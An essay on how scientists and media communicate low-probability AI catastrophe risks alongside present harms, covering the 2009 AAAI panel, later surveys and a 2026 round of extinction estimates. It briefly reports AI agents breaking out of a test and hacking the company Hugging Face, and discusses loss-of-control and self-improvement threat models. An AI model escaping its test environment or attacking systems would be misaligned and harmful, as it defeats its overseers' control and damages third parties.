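# Communicating unlikely AI catastrophes to the public alongside present harms

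## The 2009 recommendation and the questions it raises

Communicating unlikely AI catastrophes is a problem in risk communication, the field that studies how people receive and use information about hazards. Artificial intelligence already does harm, for instance through biased decisions and fraud. Some researchers also warn that AI could kill people or escape human control on a global scale. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a disaster from past cases, and experts disagree about whether it is low. A scientist or official who addresses the public therefore has to decide how likely the disaster is and on whose authority to say so, whether to mention it at all, how to phrase it, and whether discussing it will draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

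In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers recommended telling people that radical outcomes were unlikely and directing their attention to nearer problems. The advice is a single sentence in a brief interim report, but it raises most of the difficulties of communicating unlikely catastrophes alongside present harms.

### The panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The twenty-five members, counting the chairs, included Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. In its published charge, AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control over computers, and to address both the myths and the "potential realities"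 behind those concerns.

The members worked by email and phone for several months in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, Milind Tambe the one on potentially disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethical and legal challenges. On 21 and 22 February 2009 they all met at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new way to modify genetic material. The chairs wanted a report as crisp and readable as the one from that meeting. They presented highlights with six other members at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July and published the interim report in August.

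The July conference programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists the subject of Tambe's subgroup as "the nature and timing of disruptive advances". The corresponding subgroup in the August report seems to be the one on "Shorter-Term Challenges", but the account of its work contains nothing about when disruptive advances might come.

### What the panel advised

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, put the recommendation at the end of their account of McAllester's subgroup. It has four parts:

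- tell people and organisations that the radical outcomes have a low likelihood;
- share the reasons why scientists feel comfortable about them;
- educate people outside the field about what AI can do to improve human life;
- refocus attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

"Radical outcomes" covers utopia as well as catastrophe, since the chairs had in mind both films about robots out of control and the writings of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who predicted a "technological singularity", a point at which machine intelligence transforms everything. The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion" (computers design more intelligent computers, which design still more intelligent ones), a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control. The recommendation gives all three the same low likelihood, although they are separate claims. Humans might stay in charge after an intelligence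 explosion, or lose control of systems that never improved themselves.

The panel's scepticism was also only "overall", and at least one dissenter, McAllester, chaired the subgroup that had dealt with exactly these fears. On 31 July 2009, two weeks after the Pasadena briefing, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, described a conversation with him. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought that computers could out-think humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Fortnow himself believed that this would never happen. Members of the public who read the interim report would not learn that anyone on the panel held McAllester's opinion.

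The shorter-term challenges get more detail than the radical outcomes. The panel wanted more research on AI methods that protect people's privacy while still letting companies personalise their services. It also wanted machines that complement human abilities, hand control back and forth smoothly, and explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Waltz's subgroup discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. It also discussed systems that might one day advise on medical therapy or the targeting of weapons, and machines that display feelings they do not have.

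Another concern was that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about a person or an organisation over a long period and then secretly does expensive damage. The chairs knew of no such case, but they recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

So the shorter-term challenges of 2009 were largely hypothetical too. The interim report does not mention job loss or biased decisions, which are prominent in current accounts of AI's effects on people. The panel was asking the public to turn from distant possibilities to nearer ones that researchers could do something about, and "actionable" is probably the most important word in the phrase. The panel also treated the two kinds of hypothetical risk differently. It took the absence of evidence for criminal AI as a reason to start research early. For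 loss of control, it favoured research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems but wanted the public reassured in the meantime.

### What stood behind "low likelihood"

The interim report gives no probability, even as a range, for the outcomes it describes as unlikely. It also gives no period over which they are supposed to be unlikely and no count of how many members agreed. It recommends sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort but provides little of that rationale itself.

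The passage about Asilomar comes closest to giving a rationale. Horvitz and Selman explain that their meeting differed from the one in 1975 because the biologists had faced a rapid run of discoveries and had recently halted some of their own research. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful" progress, and its researchers openly called the pace disappointing. This supports "not soon" much better than it supports "unlikely", because slow progress in 2009 bears on when a powerful system might arrive but is weak evidence about whether people could control it once it did.

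Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, made a similar diagnosis in a comment printed with Horvitz and Selman's 2012 reprint of the report. He thought the panel's conclusions reflected disappointment that the field's long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He thought a breakthrough might still come before long, and that dismissing such scenarios could prove a historic mistake. Arel gave no probability either. He based his case on promising work in neuroscience and on "deep machine learning", then a niche field.

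Some panellists also asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the forms it might take. The chairs expected this work to improve understanding of how likely these phenomena were. If that research had yet to begin, it is unclear what the public was to be told under the outreach plan. Reporting a rough expert judgement is legitimate, but the message should say that it is rough, and the recommendation includes nothing about uncertainty. Other researchers were less dismissive when surveyed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in three surveys since 2016, the median respondent put the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent. The surveys used a milder version of the idea than the panel had discussed, so the two results do not contradict each other outright.

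The document is thin, but understandably so. Grosz and Stone (2018), both former panel members, recalled in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz had intended a largely internal reflection by the field on itself. An internal exercise can rely on background that outsiders lack, but it can also leave people out. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody at Asilomar came from machine ethics, the small research community that works on moral behaviour in machines.

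*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) goes too far in citing the panel as an example of "AI Risk Deniers", which it defines as people who reject any concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use. The panel does not fit that definition, because it assigned two of its three subgroups to problems such as malware, liability and privacy. The paper's other concern, that misplaced scepticism deprives safety research of resources, is reasonable when applied to the first part of the recommendation, though the panel did call for some of that research.

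### The final report

The August 2009 document is an interim report that mentions a final report "not yet issued". No final report seems to have followed. The 2012 reprint in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* still has the same sentence. AAAI's page on the panel, with a 2026 copyright notice, links to the chairs' report, the slides from the Pasadena briefing and a newspaper article, but nothing later. AAAI did publish a presidential panel report in March 2025, but it came from a separate panel of 24 researchers led by Francesca Rossi and covered 17 topics in AI research (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

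Reactions to the panel led Horvitz to propose a standing programme to Stanford University. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence started there in December 2014, with a plan to assess the field about every five years for at least a century. In the founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz wrote that anxieties about loss of control need attention "even if they are unwarranted". He said studies could reduce these anxieties either by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. The 2009 recommendation had been to give the public a conclusion, but by 2014 Horvitz was treating that conclusion as something still to find out.

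The same memo raises the question of whether anxiety about machines taking control might slow or shut down valuable AI research. The question is sensible, and it also shows that AI researchers have a stake in how worried the public is. Their reassurances may still be true, but this stake gives listeners reason to want the argument as well as the conclusion. Providing the argument is the part of the 2009 advice that the interim report itself did least to carry out.

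### Present harm, catastrophe and existential risk

The 2009 vocabulary of "radical outcomes" and "shorter-term challenges" is too loose for measuring anything, so more exact terms are useful.

*Present harms* are damage that AI systems already cause or are about to cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) and job loss. "About to cause" is deliberately a little vague, but it covers layoffs that employers have already announced and excludes mass unemployment in some later decade.

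An *AI catastrophe* is an outcome in which AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a global scale. *Existential risk* is narrower, covering only human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If an AI-designed disease killed a hundred million people and the survivors then rebuilt, that would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. Experts can therefore give a higher probability for catastrophe than for extinction without contradicting themselves, and a newspaper that swaps one word for the other changes their claim.

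The categories sort outcomes, and the same cause can lead to outcomes in different categories. Malware that learns about its victims causes present harm when it empties bank accounts. A more capable version that disabled hospitals and power supplies across several continents would cause a catastrophe. Much of the defensive research would be the same in both cases, which is one reason to be careful with any argument that treats work on catastrophe and work on present harms as competing by definition.

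### Crowding out

Whether AI catastrophes and present harms compete for attention in practice is a factual question. *Crowding out* means that attention to one problem reduces concern about, coverage of or action on another. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms.

Horvitz and Selman's interim report contains an early version of this claim. McAllester's subgroup had noted a tendency for the public, science-fiction writers and futurists to dwell on radical outcomes "while overlooking" nearer opportunities and challenges. The report has no data on this, and even if people do both, that doesn't show that dwelling on radical outcomes causes them to overlook nearer issues. People who had never heard of futurists such as Kurzweil could have been just as likely to overlook the problem of explanation in machine learning.

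Crowding out can happen at three levels, and it need not happen at all of them:

- **What people worry about.** A person who hears about extinction might worry less about fraud. She might also start to worry more about AI in general, fraud included. Researchers can test this directly, by showing randomly chosen groups different material and comparing their answers.
- **What the news covers.** A front page has limited room, so a story about catastrophe may push out one about a biased hiring tool. Or an editor who has discovered that readers care about AI may commission both. Counts of articles can show whether coverage of one topic falls as the other rises, but they rarely show why.
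- **What governments and funders do.** Parliamentary time and research budgets are limited in any one year. New concern can redirect existing money or bring in money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. The evidence here consists of bills, grants and staff, and it is hard to know what a legislature would have done otherwise.

A finding at one level does not settle the others. A parliament could spend a whole session on catastrophe while voters worried about fraud as much as before, and a survey of voters would not detect the change in parliament's attention.

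### The order of the task

The 2009 panel went almost straight to the message, skipping over earlier steps in the full task. The communicator first needs an estimate that specifies the outcome, the period it covers, and who made it. The communicator then decides whether to speak about the outcome in public at all, which depends partly on the estimate and partly on what people could do with the information. Only after that can the communicator draft a message in words or numbers. The communicator then needs to find out what the audience already believes before assuming, as the panel did, that people dwell on the wrong things. The final step is to check for displacement at whichever of the three levels the message might have an effect.

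The last step is revision, and the panel's own history shows why it matters. About five years after Asilomar, Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work, and that progress now appeared to be accelerating dramatically. In his judgement, the slow pace that had reassured the scientists was gone. AAAI's page on the panel still has the 2009 report without an update.

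## What scientists and institutions have told the public since 2009

AAAI took no further action on its 2009 report, but the public soon heard a different message from people outside the field. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, and the physicist Stephen Hawking issued his own warnings. In January 2015 Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Eric Horvitz, a past president who had convened the 2009 panel, responded with a guest post on a computing research blog, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Their longer article, *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), followed in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

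### Reassurance with reasons

Dietterich and Horvitz kept the 2009 conclusion and gave some of the reasons it had lacked. They urged colleagues to go on studying loss of control even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future". They noted that the people raising the alarm came mostly from outside computer science, and that researchers had made surprisingly little progress towards general intelligence. They also argued that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require. Some problems need so much more computation as they get larger that no rewriting of a program makes them quick to solve, which limits what a program could gain by redesigning itself.

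The complexity argument is the best of these, though it doesn't fully support the conclusion. It may rule out endless self-improvement, but improvement could still stop well above human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that nobody had studied the question formally in any depth, and that self-design might lead to "significant jumps in competencies".

They also described how AI could cause a disaster without an intelligence explosion. An autonomous system that controlled devices for synthesising biological molecules, large weapons systems or major portions of the world's financial markets could be especially dangerous without careful human oversight, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent". They did not say how likely this scenario was, so their reassurance covered only some of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

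Most of *Rise of Concerns About AI* deals with nearer-term problems: programming errors, cyberattacks on AI systems, machines that follow instructions too literally, unclear handovers of control between people and machines, and the effect of automation on jobs and wealth. It describes a harm to wages that was already under way, citing evidence that AI-based automation was partly responsible for the growing gap between economic output per person and median pay.

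Their example of an AI taking instructions too literally was a self-driving car that might drive at 125 miles an hour when a passenger asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They saw many stories about superintelligence (AI more capable than the best human minds) as variations on this problem. They wanted a system that works out what people intend and stops to ask when it is unsure. Building one would be progress on the problem in both self-driving cars and superintelligence.

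The Irish Times drew on Dietterich and Horvitz's article in *Where artificial intelligence currently stands*. It picked out programming errors, cyberattacks and the danger of automation that nobody can override, which is roughly what Dietterich and Horvitz had hoped people would talk about.

### A poll about dates becomes a poll about danger

The One Hundred Year Study that Horvitz had started at Stanford issued its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. The panel, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, said it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, the panel said, and nobody was likely to do so soon. It also worried that public suspicion might slow AI down or drive it underground, and so hold back the work of making it safe. Most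 of the report concerned daily life in a typical North American city, including lost jobs, privacy and the danger of bias in predictive policing.

"Imminent" is a claim about timing, unlike the "low likelihood" of 2009, but the two are easily confused. Also in 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 AAAI fellows, researchers honoured by the association for their work, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent thought it would never arrive. *MIT Technology Review* published his account under a headline to the effect that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity, although he had asked them about timing.

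In the same magazine that November, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 2045 falls in Etzioni's largest group and may still be terrified of it. Dafoe and Russell cited another survey, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That question was about harm, although "bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction.

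### The field begins to warn

By 2023 the field's own leaders were issuing warnings. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had made modern machine learning possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

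The sentence contains no probability, date or reasons. Leaving these out was probably necessary to get so many signatures, since people who put the risk at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign. The organisers said they hoped to open up discussion because people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. Their short preamble mentioned present harms only as part of a broad spectrum of risks already under discussion. *Nature* responded within weeks with an editorial calling for people to stop talking about doomsday while AI was already doing damage.

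AAAI returned to the subject with its presidential panel of March 2025. Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Russell, Selman, Stone and Tambe served on it, so its report carried names from most of the earlier exchanges. In the panel's survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks.

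Like Etzioni's, this question was about what a method can achieve. A respondent could doubt that larger versions of current systems would reach general intelligence and still expect another method to do so within ten years, or think that something short of general intelligence could do terrible damage. It is also unclear how many people answered the question. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025), but they could skip topics, and only slightly more than 55 percent answered the part on reasoning. About two thirds of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent a corporate research group, although the panel noted that companies were by then building the leading systems.

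The panel's chapter on ethics and safety, which Russell chaired with Vincent Conitzer, is more useful to someone who must address the public about both kinds of risk. Conitzer and Russell called it misleading to divide researchers into an ethics camp that cares about immediate harm and a safety camp that cares about the end of humanity. Both groups had long campaigned together against autonomous weapons, and an "artificial schism" would help neither. Of the members who answered, 75 percent named misinformation as a pressing ethical challenge, and 55.63 percent wanted the people working on short-term and long-term problems to coordinate better. Conitzer and Russell also wrote that it would be wrong to build AI with "a significant chance of wiping out humanity", but they did not define "significant" or give a probability for a catastrophe.

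Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that has worked on the problem since long before it became popular, showed no such restraint in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like the present ones, it will kill everyone, because developers grow these systems through training and cannot choose or inspect the goals that result. They decline to predict when anyone will build it. A reader who thinks superintelligence is centuries away can accept the whole argument and conclude that the near-term risk is tiny, but few people will learn that from the title. They write little about present harms in the book.

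Governments preferred to describe the disagreement among experts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, backed by some 30 countries. The February 2026 edition covers loss of control alongside fraud, cyberattacks and effects on employment. It gives no probability for loss of control and describes experts as divided over how likely it is. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities to cause it but are improving in relevant ways. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI also published a preliminary report that July.

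### September 2026

Two months later, on Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

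Coxon gave no probability. In his most famous sentence, he described what his colleagues believe, and he cited private conversations as support. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and then express fear in private. Another Anthropic researcher, writing in a personal capacity, added that concern tends to rise with seniority. Outsiders can't check either claim, but an anonymous survey inside the companies could test both.

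Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In a post on Wednesday, quoted by CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he put the chance that AI would kill all humans "within the next decade" above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the estimate was his own and that the company had not adopted it.

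This estimate is more specific than anything AAAI had told the public, since it has an outcome, a period and a named source, but it has no derivation. The lack of a plan is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 10 percent rather than 3 or 40, and "above" sets no upper limit.

Both men said that today's models do not threaten extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. But "the extinction line is the one that traveled," according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. For today's models to pose no extinction risk and control to be lost within sixteen months,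 AI would have to improve extremely fast. Listeners who doubt that speed have little reason to accept his dates, but the limits of today's models will not much reassure anyone who expects it.

People soon confused the two time limits. Coxon's "end of the decade" is three or four years away, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. A listener who heard both might easily conclude that there was a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030, which neither man had claimed.

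### Hinton on Newsnight

On the evening of 9 September, the BBC's *Newsnight* put Hubinger's estimate to Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and won a Nobel prize in 2024. He told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that humanity had never made beings that might soon be smarter than itself. He said it would be "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1 percent. An estimate of 10 percent seemed not unreasonable to him, "but nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Derbyshire said "Wow, oh my God" after he confirmed that he meant a 10 percent chance of all humans dying.

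*Newsnight* promoted the interview on X with that last exchange, which NDTV Profit reproduced in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. The lines the programme quoted include the figure and the gasp but not Hinton's caveat, which came earlier in the conversation.

He was later even franker, telling NDTV that he put the risk of catastrophic harm at 10 to 20 percent but that this was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, as NDTV Profit reported in *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. He was now estimating a different outcome, since "catastrophic harm" includes much that falls short of everyone dying. In October he told the *Guardian* why he uses figures. He said people would not board a bus if they heard that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing, and "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", as quoted by Common Dreams in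 *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. This is an honest answer, but it also means that the difference between his 10 and 20 percent is not informative.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, put the chance that AI would destroy the world by 2030 at zero. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said of Hinton's figure, in a podcast interview that Geo News covered in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang is right about that, but his own estimate is no more scientific than Hinton's. Hinton replied that Huang wants to sell chips. The two figures also cover different periods, so someone could think extinction almost impossible before 2030 and still put its chance near 10 percent by 2036.

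### What politicians did with it

Within three days, dozens of members of the US Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Solender (2026) collected their proposals in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill he had already introduced, which would make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, preferred "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said the country needs AI to flourish.

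The people who controlled the House's timetable were less moved. The House had four more working days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats described AI as a task for 2027 if they won. The senior Democrat on one committee, who asked Solender for anonymity, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported the select committee, partly because it would make other people's staff learn about AI.

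President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was worried instead about losing to China, as The Indian Express reported in *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. He later called fears about AI a "hoax". A UK Cabinet Office spokesperson told CBS News that the government's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's latest model the week before, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. The spokesperson neither gave a probability nor disputed Hubinger's.

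Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, found the thread "highly concerning". It reminded him of asking Elon Musk on his podcast a year earlier for the odds that AI destroys humanity, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Musk answered 10 to 20 percent. That was much the same number as the thread's, and Musk is much more famous than the researcher who wrote it, but his answer caused no comparable stir in Congress.

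The number alone cannot explain the reaction. Events in the preceding weeks had prepared people for it. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta had then admitted to hacks by their own systems, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace the technology. It was also hard to accuse Coxon of self-interest, because he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares were due to vest.

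### The complaint about the reporting

An essay in Prospect complained that, despite extensive coverage of Coxon and Hubinger, reporters had hardly examined where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. The linguist Emily Bender objected to how the news "constructed" expertise. She argued that industry figures were readily believed whether they were enthusiastic or terrified, while critics were ignored or put in a "sceptics box". She wanted many more kinds of expert to be heard.

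The complaint is largely fair about Hubinger's figure. Reports generally attributed it correctly and gave context such as the Hugging Face attack. But the attack is evidence that AI agents can evade their controls, and it takes several further steps to get from there to a 10 percent chance that everybody dies. A reporter could have asked Hubinger what those steps were, or what would make him halve the number. Derbyshire had less to uncover, because Hinton had volunteered that nobody knew how to make the estimate, but she still treated the figure as the news.

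Bender's demand for other experts makes sense even to someone who shares Coxon's fears. A pretraining researcher knows how quickly models are improving, but whether a hostile system could kill everyone also depends on virology, power grids, military command and how governments behave in an emergency. Working at an AI company gives someone no special knowledge of those subjects. The Prospect essay is weaker where it emphasizes Coxon's junior rank, which doesn't show whether he is right. The writer had to concede immediately that Hinton, who is far from junior, agrees with much of what Coxon said.

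Other critics questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of frightening politicians into rules that would protect it from competition, and the left-wing writer Richard Seymour saw the warnings as corporate hype. The Nation quoted both in *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. The investor Michael Burry suspected that the companies wanted to raise their valuations before going public, according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. These suspicions are reasonable about executives with shares to sell, but they don't explain well why Coxon accused his own employer of gambling with people's lives. Conitzer and Russell had already wondered in the AAAI report whether a company gains from the story that its product will end humanity.

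### Who speaks, and about which harms

Conitzer and Russell also offer an explanation for the long period of reassurance and its end. AI went through several "winters", periods when funding and reputation collapsed after researchers had promised too much. The researchers who remained learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. On this account, the calm of 2009 and 2016 was partly professional habit, because researchers who had suffered for their predecessors' wild optimism were unlikely to make extreme negative predictions in public. Some leading academics have since signed public warnings.

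The speakers have changed again since 2023. AAAI and Stanford used panels, and hundreds of people signed the extinction statement. In September 2026, individual employees posted on a social network, some of them adding that they did not speak for their company. This probably explains why the public now gets numbers. Twenty-five people on a panel will struggle to agree on a percentage, so they settle for "low likelihood" or record that experts differ, while one person can type "10%" in a minute. But panel members have at least had the chance to object to a vague phrase before it is published, and Hubinger posted his figure without that check.

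Critics of researchers who warn of AI catastrophe now raise the present harms that scientists once raised themselves. Dietterich and Horvitz played down the distant risk and listed nearer ones in the same article, to shift readers' attention from one to the other. In the passages of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts that newspapers quoted, neither man mentioned biased decisions, fraud or lost jobs, but their critics did. The Prospect essay listed AI-generated rubbish online, stolen intellectual property, the energy that data centres use and displaced workers. It quoted Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks that regulating for "a future fantasy" means giving up on governing the technology that exists. The Nation pointed to Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and argued that talk of disobedient AI helps people avoid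 thinking about AI that obeys. The article did not dismiss the researchers' fears, and called for nationalising AI companies and creating an international non-proliferation system for AI.

Both pieces assert the distraction hypothesis without measuring it. The events of the summer are also hard to sort into present harms and possible catastrophes. OpenAI's agents damaged a real company when they broke into Hugging Face, which makes the attack a present harm, but Coxon cited it as a "warning shot" for something far worse.

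## Establishing how likely a catastrophe is, and according to whom

In the autumn of 2026, an estimate of 10 percent could mean at least four things. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10 percent or more. In a survey of AI researchers published that September, the median estimate for extinction or something similarly permanent was 10 percent. On a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, the median expert estimated a 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, if AI advances rapidly before 2030. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030.

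The last group sounds the most alarmed, but a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic, even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute calls a loss of that size a "major harm event" and reserves "catastrophe" for the deaths of more than 10 percent of the people alive, or over 800 million. So before quoting a probability, a communicator has to find out what outcome and period it covers, what conditions it assumes, who answered, and which statistic was used to combine their answers.

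Conditions are the easiest of these to lose. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An estimate without such a condition includes the forecaster's guess about whether governments will step in. A low figure may therefore reflect an expectation that governments will regulate, and in that case it is a mistake to cite it as a reason not to.

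Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who had come to Harvard to hear Soares talk about his book. They used a question that had a median answer of 5 percent among AI researchers, but added the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40 to 60 percent band to the 60 to 80 percent band. Most of the gap between the audience and the researchers is probably due to the kind of people who attend a talk about extinction. But the added assumption, the multiple-choice format and more than two years of AI progress between the two surveys may also have contributed, and the design can't separate these effects.

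### The AI Impacts surveys

The researchers' 5 percent figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, and a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The results below are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

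| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

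In the first row, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority of high answers pulls it up. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 13 and 60 percent. Their median, the middle answer, is 5 and their mean is 16.2, as in the survey. If the highest answer were 90 instead of 60, the mean would rise to 22.2 and the median would stay at 5. The mean is closer to what a minister needs if she doesn't know whom to believe and weights everyone equally, but a few careless answers can distort it.

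The median for loss of control, in the second row, is twice the median for AI causing extinction in any way. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of those ways and can't be more likely than all of them together. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size shouldn't differ so much if researchers had a settled number in mind. Naming the mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding the hundred-year limit didn't change the median. Either most respondents expected any disaster to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the period.

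The last question had the lowest mean answer, although one would expect it to have the highest, since it assumes very capable machines and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. Respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and leaving room for the other four may have lowered their estimates for the worst one.

Dietterich, the former AAAI president, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". The article notes that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence for some questions. This applies to only the last of the four questions in the table.

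A more serious worry is that unconcerned researchers did not take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. She also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as respondents overall, 5 percent. This is her best evidence, because people who hardly think about the subject are unlikely to have taken part to promote it. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, it is unclear how much the answer reflects expertise.

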